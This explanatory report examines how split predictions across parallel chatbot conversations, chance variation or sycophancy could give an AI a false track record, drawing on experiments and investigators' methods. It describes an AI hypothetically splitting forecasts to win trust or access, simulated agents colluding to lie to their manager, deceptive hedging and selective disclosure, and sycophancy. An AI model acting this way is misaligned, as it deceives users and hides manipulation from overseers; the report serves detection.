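# Detecting AI systems that build trust by coordinating behaviour across parallel conversations

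## How a false track record is made from many separate conversations

A split-prediction scheme makes someone with no forecasting skill look able to predict events. The schemer gives different people opposite predictions of the same event, waits for the result, and continues only with those who received the correct one. After several rounds, a few recipients have seen only correct predictions. The run of successes that each of them has seen is an apparent track record, which may not reflect how often the source is right overall.

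The scheme used to require a mailing list. An AI model that answers millions of people in separate, private conversations similarly reaches many recipients who can't see what the others received. A model, or a business using one, might therefore be able to build unearned trust in the same way, which raises the question of how anyone would find out.

### The arithmetic

A schemer could start with 1,024 people and ten events with a yes/no outcome, such as whether a certain share will close higher on Friday. Before the first event, the schemer tells 512 people "yes" and the other 512 "no". Whatever the share does, 512 people have received a correct prediction. The schemer never writes to the others again, and splits the remaining 512 into two groups of 256 for the second event. After five events, 32 people have received only correct predictions, and after ten, one person has.

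If N people start and there are k events, N/2^k people are left with an unbroken run. For a million users and ten events, that is 1,000,000/1,024, or about 977 people.

The halving makes it certain that one of the 1,024 recipients will see ten correct predictions in a row, so the run is not evidence of skill. That person will probably rule out guesswork because a guesser does get ten such calls right only once in 1,024 tries. Nothing in their own letters reveals the scheme. Over the ten rounds, the schemer sends 2,046 predictions (1,024 + 512 + ... + 2), of which exactly 1,023 come true. This pooled record, which scores together all the claims made to everyone about the same events, is no better than chance.

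If the schemer tossed a coin to choose each person's prediction, instead of splitting the group exactly in half before each event, the expected number of perfect records would still be N/2^k, but the actual number would vary. With 1,024 people, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one perfect record after ten events. With a million people, the count would usually fall between 915 and 1,040, so the schemer would not need to keep the groups equal or keep groups at all.

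The idea is at least seventy years old. Van Maanen, in *Letters from a clairvoyant*, traces it to a short story by Antony Ferry, published in the Canadian magazine Maclean's in April 1954, and to a 1957 episode of Alfred Hitchcock's television series based on that story. The mathematician John Allen Paulos later applied it to the stock market in his book *Innumeracy*. His imaginary adviser sends out 32,000 letters, ends up with 500 people who have seen six correct calls, and charges each of them $500 for a seventh. In the Mail & Guardian's *How I didn't make my millions* (2003), Paulos tells it with 64,000 newsletters and about 1,000 people left.

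In Ferry's plot, the swindler picks the final tip arbitrarily, but it turns out to be right, so the main character makes a good deal of money and has no reason to complain. A postal official says that most of the people who lost money are too embarrassed to come forward. User complaints may therefore be an unreliable way to detect this kind of scheme.

The scheme is also called "the Baltimore stockbroker". According to the newsletter Breaking Nasdaq, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg has said he knows of no real stockbroker who did it. This report later describes the closest cases from finance and betting, along with the methods investigators use.

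### "The System"

At least one person has carried the scheme out in full, though for television. In *The System*, which Channel 4 broadcast in Britain in February 2008, the illusionist Derren Brown claimed to have a foolproof way of predicting the winner of a horse race. Khadisha, a single mother from London, had been receiving anonymous emails that each named a winner 24 hours ahead, and five in a row were right. Brown then met her and urged her to raise as much money as she could for a sixth race. She raised £4,000, some of it from her father.

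Brown later explained the method to viewers. According to Shakeshaft, in the programme guide *Derren Brown*, he split 7,776 people into six groups and tipped a different horse to each group in a six-horse race. That left 1,296 people after the first race, then 216, 36 and 6, and only Khadisha after the fifth. Walker (2008), in a review also titled *Derren Brown*, reports the same figures, and the arithmetic is correct (6^5 = 7,776). With m possible outcomes, N/m^k of the original N people remain after k rounds. Each participant had a 1 in 7,776 chance (about 0.013%) of seeing five winners, but someone was certain to see them.

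| Events so far | 1,024 people, two outcomes | 7,776 people, six outcomes | 1,000,000 people, two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 7,776 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 512 | 1,296 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 256 | 216 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 128 | 36 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 1 | – | about 977 |

The bookmakers' odds did not affect the scheme. Brown assigned the same number of people to each horse, so a sixth of them stayed in whether the favourite or an outsider won. Walker mentions that one of Khadisha's horses came through from the back only because the others fell. That must have looked uncanny to her, but it didn't matter to Brown which horse won.

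Brown could not use the system for the sixth race because only one person was left to receive a tip, and the horse he had named lost. He then announced that he had changed his mind at the counter and backed the winner instead, and Khadisha went home with £13,000. Walker disliked this ending, with some justice, because viewers had just spent an hour hearing that nobody had predicted anything, and the ending encouraged them to think that Brown could predict winners after all.

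Walker also noticed that the emails were convincing because recipients assumed either that nobody else was getting them or that everybody else was getting the same tips. A chatbot's users can easily make the second assumption, because people expect the same software to give everyone the same answer.

### From letters to instances

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, handling one conversation or one task. If ten thousand people ask about the same football match on the same evening, ten thousand instances may answer them, all running the same trained network but each working only from the text in its own conversation. An ordinary user also sees only their own conversation. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tests whether one instance can leave signals in ordinary prose for another to pick up when neither has access to the other's context or past output. Most of the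 models tested did badly once they had to hide the signal, but one did very well.

Two other parties can see more. The provider is the company that runs the model, and it can see many of the model's conversations. The operator is a business or person who builds a service on the model and writes its standing instructions. These roles appear in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It notes that operators are often not following a conversation as it happens, and that users may be unable to see what the operator has told the model. It also notes that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, and that Anthropic, the provider, can see patterns that individual conversations may not reveal. A split-prediction scheme would be one such pattern.

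Someone running the scheme by post also needs a ledger of who got which prediction and who is still receiving them. An isolated instance has no ledger, but memory between sessions supplies part of one. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, unless the user turns the feature off. OpenAI also judges its memory system by whether it accounts for the passage of time, so that by Sunday it treats a party planned for "next Saturday" as past. The same ability would let an instance work out that a forecast's date has passed and that the result should be known.

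An AI system's memory of its chats with one user holds nothing about what other users heard. It does cover what matters most for persuading that user, which is what they were told and, if the result is available, whether it came true. An instance could bring up its correct predictions and leave out the wrong ones. Users who got bad predictions also tend to leave on their own, and those who remain keep using the system because what they saw of it went well. OpenAI lets users check some of this by listing, under certain answers, the past chats or connected emails behind them, but the list can only show a user their own history.

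### Who, if anyone, is behind it

An apparent track record can come about in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

In the first case, an operator sets up the false record. For example, a betting-tips company might build an app on a provider's model. For half its customers, the standing instructions say that the company's analysts favour the home side, and for the other half they say the away side. The customer database records who received which tip. Each instance passes on the tip in its instructions, and its own conversation need not look dishonest. Askell and Carlsmith say clearly that operators may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. But an instance that sees only one half of the split has very little evidence of deception, because "our analysts favour the home side" is an ordinary thing for a tips company to write.

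The model itself may instead produce the split, to pursue an aim that neither the operator nor the provider gave it. For example, it might build enough trust that users later follow its advice or grant it access without checking. As of December 2026, no case of a model doing this is publicly known.

There is evidence about some of the behaviours involved. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists seven kinds of strategic behaviour, including deception and influence operations. The researchers ran 11 reasoning models through invented scenarios based on that list and detected risky behaviour at rates from about 14% to 73%, depending on the model. These rates cover all seven kinds together, and the scenarios were written to draw such behaviour out, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do any of it with real users.

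*When Agents Collude* (2026) comes closer to coordination. In a simulated trading firm, three agents, all running on Google's Gemma-3-27B model, traded on inside information about a merger. When their manager asked whether they had known of the merger beforehand, they agreed in private to deny it and then gave the same false account. However, they had a private channel in which to coordinate the lie, and instances talking to separate members of the public normally don't. A split-prediction scheme would also require the instances to tell different stories to different people over weeks and follow up on the results.

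A false track record can also form without anyone planning it. A model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, so by chance some users get a run of good answers and others a run of bad ones, and the unlucky users gradually leave. An investigator would find no instruction or hidden aim, but the remaining users may be as convinced as Khadisha was.

A single user cannot tell these situations apart, but an investigator might be able to. An operator's scheme should leave traces in the operator's instructions and customer records. A model's own scheme might leave traces in its written reasoning or in the way its answers depend on each user's history. If some users were just luckier than others, without any plan, that would show up only in the pooled record of their conversations.

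### Opposite claims, uneven confidence and hedges

The predictions themselves need not be flat contradictions. Suppose that two users, Ana and Ben, each ask a chatbot on Monday whether the central bank will cut interest rates on Thursday. (All the exchanges here are invented.)

In the simplest version, the AI tells Ana "Yes, it will cut" and tells Ben "No, it will hold." The bank cuts rates. Ana writes back on Friday, "You called it! What about next month?", and receives another firm answer. Ben doesn't return. This is Brown's method with two horses, and it is the easiest form to catch because the provider's logs contain two incompatible statements about the same event.

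The chatbot could instead make the same claim to both of them with different confidence. Ana reads, "It will cut. I'd put it at 95%." Ben reads, "A cut is slightly more likely, perhaps 55%." If the bank cuts, Ana has seen a confident forecast prove right. If it holds, Ana may well give up on the chatbot, while Ben replies, "Well, you did say it was close," and keeps using it. Both were told to expect a cut, so a search for contradictory answers would find nothing. The two forecasts average 75%, which looks sensible, but neither of them was given that figure. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness, which is that a language model can produce confidence and warmth independently of any demonstrated competence.

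A system can also hedge, wording or weighting a claim so that people can remember it as right whatever happens. Ana and Ben both read, "The bank is leaning towards a cut, though a surprise hold wouldn't shock me." If the bank cuts, the follow-up is "As I said, it was leaning that way." If it holds, the follow-up is "As I warned you, a hold was on the cards." Both follow-ups quote the original accurately, but each leaves out the half that failed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* makes the general point that selective disclosure can change what a person decides even when every disclosed fact is true.

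An honest statement of uncertainty is different. A speaker who says "I'd put a cut at 60%" commits to a number, and anyone who collects enough such forecasts can check them against what happened. Askell and Carlsmith similarly ask Claude to convey no more and no less confidence than it has, and they treat deliberately vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty. This is what Anthropic wants, and the company concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

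Hedging also keeps more of the audience than the classic scheme of opposite claims, which loses half at every event. A hedge loses only the people who remember it as a miss. If, for illustration, four in five users remember each hedge as a hit, an audience of N shrinks to N × 0.8^10 after ten events. Out of 1,024 people, about 110 would still be impressed, compared with one under the classic scheme.

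## Why a lucky streak persuades people

An ordinary user doesn't know that a source is splitting its predictions, so for them ten correct answers are real evidence of skill, and it is reasonable to trust the source more. How much more depends on what they believed at the start. Someone who knows about the splitting can learn nothing about the source's skill from a perfect run.

### How much ten correct answers should count

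Bayes' rule updates the odds that a person gave to a claim beforehand by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a source is either a skilled forecaster who gets 90% of yes/no questions right or a guesser who gets 50% right. The skilled forecaster has about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9^10), and the guesser has about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10). The likelihood ratio in favour of skill is therefore (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357.

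If the predictions arrive in letters from a stranger, and the reader thinks one such stranger in 10,000 has real skill, the odds of skill start at 1 to 9,999 and end at 357 to 9,999. That is a probability of about 3.4%, so the reader should still attribute the run to luck. A chatbot user who started out thinking there was a 1 in 100 chance that the system could predict such events ends at odds of 357 to 99, or about 78%.

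| Belief beforehand that the source is skilled | After 5 correct answers | After 10 correct answers | Chance that the 11th answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% | 81% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 97.5% | 89% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.7% | 90% |

The same ten answers therefore persuade a chatbot's user much more than they persuade the reader of a stranger's letters, and the user has made no mistake in the arithmetic. People have good reason to think that an AI system may be skilled, because many of them have watched one fix their code or explain a contract. But this experience may concern the wrong subject. A system that is excellent at contracts might still be no better than a coin flip at predicting next week's share prices, and the user's starting belief should be about its skill at predicting share prices.

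Even a user who considers the possibility of a split-prediction scheme can't detect one from a run of correct predictions alone. Someone who joins such a scheme at the beginning has a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing ten correct predictions, the same as with an honest guesser. The run therefore favours skill over a scheme by the same factor of 357 as it favours skill over guessing. Any reason to suspect a scheme has to come from other evidence, such as what the source stands to gain.

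The factor of 357 also assumes that the questions were hard. Suppose they were about ten football matches, and each favourite had an 80% chance of winning. Always naming the favourite would give about an 11% chance of getting all ten right, and a source with 90% accuracy would be only 1.125^10, or about 3.2, times as likely to do so. The user who started at 1 in 100 should then end at about 3%. People impressed by a streak may not ask how often the obvious answer would have been right.

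### Hearing about the streak from someone else

The calculation applies only to someone who saw the streak from its start. Suppose a chatbot gives Ana ten correct predictions and she posts about it online. Her readers can't use the factor of 357, because they wouldn't be reading about her if the predictions had been wrong.

If the chatbot has a million users and guesses, about 977 of them will see a perfect record after ten events. If it is 90% accurate, about 349,000 will. Either way, at least one user is almost certain to report a perfect record, so a reader who comes across such a report learns almost nothing about the chatbot's accuracy. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a reader who started at 1 in 100 should stay there. Television viewers were in the same position when they saw Khadisha, who was shown only because all her tips had won.

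The readers would need to know what share of users had a perfect record, since 35% would point to skill and 0.1% to guessing. They can't work out that share from surviving users' testimonials, however many there are, because the testimonials don't show how many people started. A reader who picked a user at random, before knowing that user's results, could treat a perfect run as evidence of skill without discounting it. Ana's sister could do the same if Ana would have told her about the chatbot whatever happened.

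Surviving users can also mislead each other when they meet on a forum for the chatbot's fans. The people whose predictions failed are unlikely to be there, so each survivor should expect to meet another even if the chatbot is guessing. Two survivors might wrongly multiply the odds from their separate runs and get 357 × 357, or about 127,000 to one in favour of skill.

### Paying for predictions of a coin toss

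Experiments have tested what people infer from a lucky streak, as opposed to what they should infer. The most direct one used coins, because nobody should think that a fair coin is predictable. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) ran a split-prediction scheme on 378 students in Thailand and Singapore, using a method they credit to Derren Brown's television programme.

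Each student sat in a cubicle with five numbered envelopes taped to the table. Each envelope held a prediction, heads or tails, for one of five coin tosses. Before each toss, the student could pay 10 tokens to open the matching envelope, and then had to bet at least 10 tokens on the result. A correct bet paid double. Students who didn't pay could open the envelope for free after the toss, so everybody saw whether the predictions were right. To show that the tosses were fair, the researchers used coins from the students, had volunteers toss them in front of the room, and changed both coin and tosser during the session. They didn't say who had made the predictions or how.

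Because the researchers split the predictions evenly at every toss, some students were bound to see four correct ones before the last round.

Fifty-five students bought a prediction before the first toss. The researchers focused on the other 323, who had at first acted as if the predictions were worthless. Among those who then saw only correct predictions, the share who paid for one rose from about 9% in round two to 43% in round five. Among those who saw both correct and incorrect predictions, it stayed between about 1% and 4%.

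The later figures are based on few people, since the scheme discards half of them at each step. In the paper's appendix, 14 of 160 people bought in round two, 14 of 81 in round three, 13 of 42 in round four and 10 of 22 in round five. The last figure is 45%, slightly above the 43% in the main text. Its standard 95% margin of error runs from about 27% to 65%, so the steady rise over four rounds is better evidence than the final percentage.

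Between 72% and 89% of buyers, depending on the round, bet in line with the prediction in the envelope. They also staked an estimated 27% to 51% more than non-buyers in the last three rounds, although the estimate for round four was too uncertain to rule out chance. Students who did well on a paid test of probability were no less susceptible to a streak. When asked why they had bought, people with four correct predictions mostly cited the record, with answers such as "The past predictions were correct."

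The same students expected a run of heads to end, although they expected a run of correct predictions to continue. After two or three heads in a row, they were about 30 percentage points less likely to bet on heads. Powdthavee and Riyanto connect this to a model by the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, in which people expect even short random sequences to look balanced. Someone who thinks a guesser's hits and misses should soon even out will find an unbroken run of hits more surprising than they should, and will too readily see skill in it. The model allows for this mistake only when people already think skill is possible, as with fund managers, but the coin experiment suggests they make it even when they don't.

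Students who had seen four wrong predictions in a row also bought more often, at 17%, and those buyers tended to bet against the envelope's prediction. That makes sense if they had come to expect wrong predictions, because a source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right. Some of the people a postal swindler drops from the list might therefore still be interested.

Buying a prediction was a mistake, but a student could have had a sensible reason to do it without believing in magic. Powdthavee and Riyanto raise the objection that students might have suspected a trick, and even a slight suspicion could justify buying. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the researchers have somehow made the envelopes infallible. Four correct predictions are 16 times more likely in that case than by luck, so the 1% becomes about 14%. The student should then expect the next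 prediction to be right about 57% of the time, and on a bet of more than about 72 tokens that advantage would cover the 10-token fee. Students in Singapore started with 300 tokens, so a bet of that size was possible.

### Telling people how it was done

One way to test the idea that people suspect a trick is to explain the trick to them. In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore, split into four groups. The first group had the original set-up. The second saw a diagram, before the first toss, of how the predictions would be divided among the students. For the third, the 10-point fee became a donation to the charity CARE International. The fourth had both the diagram and the donation.

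The table shows how many of the students who had seen only correct predictions went on to pay or donate for the next one.

| Correct predictions so far | Paying, split not explained | Paying, split explained | Donating, split not explained | Donating, split explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 94 (16%) | 10 of 99 (10%) | 23 of 80 (29%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| 2 | 10 of 45 (22%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |
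| 3 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| 4 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

The original result held up. In the group with the original set-up, buying rose with each correct prediction, from 16% to 36%. These percentages include people who bought in the first round, but the earlier study's figures don't, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable.

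The paper concludes that explaining the split removes most of the demand. The results support this, but the groups are too small to settle it. Each figure in the last row is based on 10 to 12 people, so one student changing their mind would move it by 8 to 10 percentage points. After two correct predictions, the explanation made no difference. In the paper's statistical model, explaining the split weakened the effect of a four-prediction streak by about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 18, which is compatible with no effect. The explanation probably does have some effect, since it tells people outright that the envelopes are worthless, but it probably doesn't work on everybody, since 2 of the 12 still paid.

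The effect of the donation is clearer. Nine out of ten students gave money for a fifth prediction after four correct ones, and in the model the streak's extra effect in this group is well beyond what chance would produce. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that people hoped a good deed would keep their luck going. A simpler explanation is that people enjoy giving to charity, especially when they have been winning. But enjoyment alone doesn't explain why, in all four groups, people who had paid or donated then tended to follow the prediction and bet more on it. Either way, people can keep following a lucky source for reasons that have little to do with believing in its skill, and correcting that belief may then not be enough.

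### What people expect of an AI system

Unlike the envelopes, an AI system has a reputation, and some people credit it with foresight before it has predicted anything. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, showed this with a game based on Newcomb's paradox. A player can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first always holds $1. The second holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that the player will take only that box, and nothing if it has predicted that the player will take both. The prediction is fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only the second. Giving up that dollar makes sense mainly to someone who thinks the AI has foreseen their choice.

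In the largest of the four studies, with 601 people, between 42% and 45% left the dollar behind when they believed an AI system had made the prediction, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box. On average, players estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% and the random device's at about 50%. They had no information about the AI's record, and no AI had predicted anything.

The belief was also slow to fade. In another of the studies, people played five rounds against a supposed AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. Anyone who took only one saw the prediction fail and won nothing, yet 31% still took one box in the fifth round. Average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed near 58% throughout.

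Human experts can have this head start too. When Naito and Shirado presented similar choices to people as short stories about job interviews and phone deals, a human expert's prediction swayed them somewhat more than an AI's. It is fair to compare a chatbot with a stranger who sends letters, but an established human forecaster might have the same advantage as the chatbot.

People may also count a prediction as correct without any event to check it against. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) gave participants invented predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly from an AI system, astrology or a personality test. Participants generally found them convincing whatever the source. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people rated favourable AI predictions about themselves as more valid and reliable than unfavourable ones. A prediction that almost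 everybody would accept has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so ten of them should barely change a user's trust in the system. If users count them as ten correct predictions, flattery can create an apparent track record even when the system doesn't give different predictions in different conversations.

### Advisers that argue their case

Unlike an envelope, a chatbot can also explain why it was right last time and why the user should believe it now. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how a good or bad record affects people's trust in such an adviser.

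Participants in the four experiments first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser had instructions to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers noted whether the participant was persuaded.

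In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, an adviser that had been right all four times before persuaded 95% of them, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had been wrong every time still persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 other students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made little difference. The corresponding rates were 90%, 88% and 89%.

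In both of those experiments, the students were unsure of their answers to the final question, which made them easy to persuade. The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The final question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer for an adviser with a perfect record, compared with 21% for an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 48% gave up their correct answer for the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% for the one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

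In this experiment, four correct answers were enough for an AI adviser to talk 67% of people out of something they knew. This is the most worrying result here for anyone concerned about false track records, because a swindler's final tip relies on the same kind of trust. A bare message stating the wrong answer, from a source with the same perfect record, persuaded only 25%. The record and the conversation each seem to contribute separately to persuasion.

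The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, using 386 American adults recruited online, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. The AI persuaded 90% of people when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right only half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one, which is not a reliable difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave consistently and so give more weight to its record. They also suggest that the human advisers may have received less credit for being right because they explained their answers poorly. These advisers were other participants, who had to defend assigned answers that they often didn't understand. If this second explanation is right, a knowledgeable human could benefit from a lucky streak as much as an AI does.

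The evidence that errors reduce trust in an AI is much stronger than the evidence that a good record raises trust above its starting level. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, and the rise to 90% by the fifth was not statistically significant. The AI happened to argue for the truth more often in the first conversations, which made it more persuasive in them. A comparison that allowed for this showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers hadn't planned it, and the result weakened when they included more of the data. A split-prediction scheme run by a chatbot might therefore work less by building trust than by preserving it, since the remaining users never saw a failure.

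Even the participants who noticed that their adviser was unreliable had trouble saying why. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had been wrong every time rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the adviser had been instructed to mislead them. Users who notice that a system is giving bad predictions may well report a fault rather than deliberate deception, if they report anything.

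These results come from short, single-sitting conversations about questions with no money at stake. The participants in the first three experiments were all students at one American university. Each experiment used a single model, GPT-4.5 in the first three and GPT-5 in the last. Participants got either immediate, indisputable feedback or none, whereas a real user might wait weeks for a result and then argue about what it meant.

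*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) used a different kind of task and found a somewhat different pattern in how trust changes. The study asked 1,511 people to estimate how likely couples were to want a second date after meeting at a speed-dating event. Participants made their own estimate, saw an AI system's, and could then revise theirs. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, so someone who went from 40% to 60% after the AI estimated 80% had moved half the distance.

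Some participants saw an explanation of how the AI reached its estimates, and some found out after each couple what had really happened. Finding out raised trust more, and more reliably, than any explanation did. Trust may have been able to rise here because participants could move part of the way towards the AI's estimate, while in the experiments by Jones and colleagues most had already given in completely by the end of the first conversation. In both studies, trust fell after the AI failed. When participants in the dating task had followed the AI and its estimate turned out to be further from the truth than their own first guess, they trusted it less on the next couples and often moved away from its estimates.

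Users who judge an AI by its results and ignore its explanations are behaving sensibly, because a correct forecast is harder to produce than a fluent explanation. But a split-prediction scheme controls those results. Ahn and colleagues also found that the extra trust did little to improve people's accuracy, even though the AI was better at the task than they were.

### The experiment that nobody has run

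As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested a split-prediction scheme run by a conversational AI. Powdthavee and Riyanto did split predictions among participants, but delivered them in envelopes, without conversation. Jones and colleagues used advisers that talked, but they set each adviser's accuracy in advance and used questions whose answers were already known.

Adding the existing results together isn't enough to predict the outcome. A chatbot's reputation and its ability to argue should make a streak more persuasive than it was in the coin experiments. Delay could make it less persuasive, because a user who waits three weeks for a result may forget the forecast unless the chatbot reminds them. People outside a laboratory can also check other sources, or stop using the chatbot after one miss.

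Such an experiment would have to be large, for the same reason that the coin studies ended with so few people. Of the 750 students in the 2024 study, only 44 had four correct predictions, and they were spread over four groups. Researchers would need to start with 3,200 people per group to end with 100 in each who had seen five correct forecasts. They would need far fewer if they asked about past events and chose which answers to get right, as Jones and colleagues did, but participants would then know that the answers could be looked up. A company with millions of users could easily find enough people.

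## How selective success can arise without a plan

A chatbot can appear to have a good track record without anyone planning it if its answers vary by chance and disappointed users leave. The same can happen if it tends to lean towards what each user already believes.

### Different answers to the same question

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, normally choosing each partly at random but favouring likelier ones. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) explains that developers want this randomness because it keeps answers from becoming repetitive. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, list two other reasons a forecasting system may answer differently when asked the same question again. Its searches may return different material, and the software that does the model's arithmetic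 doesn't always produce the same result.

A model's forecast usually changes only a little when the same question is repeated. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models how likely cancer drug trials were to run to completion, and asked six times about 150 of the trials. For a typical trial, the six estimates had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less consistent, and its estimate jumped between 0% and 100% for 21% of the trials. The models also recognised many of the trials and may have remembered how they ended, so forecasts of unknown outcomes could vary more.

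A difference of 2 points matters mostly when the forecast is close to 50%. If the estimates centre on 52%, about one user in six will hear that the event probably won't happen, but almost nobody will if they centre on 60%. So users are most likely to hear opposite answers about the events that are hardest to predict. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that running a small forecasting model twice changed its forecasts by 6 points on average and flipped 12% of them.

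Advice can vary more than forecasts do. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, gave GPT-5.2 each request for investment advice five times. The share of savings it recommended putting into stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven other models twice and found less variation, with recommendations differing by 0.6 to 4.2 points on average. Those models only had to return a number, while GPT-5.2 wrote free-form advice that a second model turned into numbers. Ordinary users get free-form advice, so the larger figure may be closer to their experience.

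*ALLMTS* (2026) tested ways of sorting patients by urgency. When the model relied on web search, its answer changed at least once over repeated runs in 13 of 50 cases.

### When nearly everyone hears the same answer

These differences are small compared with what a model's answers have in common. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts from a model for each of 6,075 sets of information. Only about 4% of the variation was between repeated forecasts from the same set, and the rest was between sets. Aitchison and colleagues similarly found that a second forecast from the same model added little to the first.

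Even models from different companies often agree. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations on 24 large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, prompting each model separately. When all three gave a recommendation other than "hold" on the same stock, all three recommendations were "buy" about 96% to 97% of the time. Excluding "hold" probably overstates their agreement, but instances of a single model should agree at least as often as models from three different companies.

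A model's slight preference can also produce nearly unanimous answers across conversations when users want a plain answer. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested models by telling them to choose among three options with set probabilities. When the most likely option had a probability of only 40%, the models chose it almost every time. If models treat their own estimates the same way, a model that estimates a 60% chance of a rate cut will answer "yes" to nearly everyone who asks whether one is coming.

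This leaves few people with a lucky streak. Suppose a million users ask the same ten yes/no questions, and the chatbot's more common answer is right on six of them. A user will see ten correct answers only by getting the common answer to those six and the rare answer to the other four. If 80% of users get the common answer each time, about 420 people will see ten correct answers. If 97% do, the expected number is less than one. An even split would produce about 977, the same number as in the deliberate scheme.

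However, real users don't all ask the same ten questions. Suppose a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, and 60% of its answers are right. If each user asks a different random set of ten questions, about 6,000 users in a million (0.6^10) will get ten correct answers because they happened to ask questions the chatbot gets right. An investigator who searched the conversations for contradictory answers would find none.

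### Answers that lean towards the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with what the user seems to believe. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates it with two invented conversations about intermittent fasting. The AI tells a hopeful user that the evidence is encouraging and a sceptical user that it looks weak.

The same habit could lead a chatbot to give users conflicting predictions. Suppose it agreed with everyone's guess about the central bank's next decision. It would tell Ana, who expects a rate cut, that there will be one, and tell Ben, who expects no change, that rates will stay the same. The predictions would differ because the users' guesses did, so the chatbot would not need to track what it had told each person. Each user would find it exactly as accurate as their own guesses. Someone who guessed right ten times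 in a row would see a chatbot with a perfect record, although it had only repeated those guesses.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a person who reasons correctly will become overconfident if they treat an AI system's agreement as independent evidence, because the system chose what to tell them based on what they had already said.

Real chatbots don't agree with everything. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions of 30 kinds, including a stock-market forecast. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI model. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after these conversations than those who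 had no conversation. The advice was slanted, but it apparently still contained enough information to change minds. When the researchers instructed the model to be more sycophantic, the 29-point gap rose to 59 points and the conversations did less to bring people together.

Memory can make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, and compared the personal advice that models gave with and without a summary of what the student had said. With the summary, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

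Factual questions gave a different result. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that, for eight of nine models, personal information made no significant difference to how often the model agreed with users' incorrect answers to test questions. A forecast falls somewhere between the two cases, because it will eventually prove right or wrong but the model can't look up the outcome when the user asks.

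Some advice should depend on the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that a model should accept a reliable correction, and a financial adviser should ask how much risk a client will take. The difficulty is how strongly the answer affects the advice. Bakshi and colleagues took real households whose answer to that question had changed after two years, and changed only that answer in their profiles. The recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

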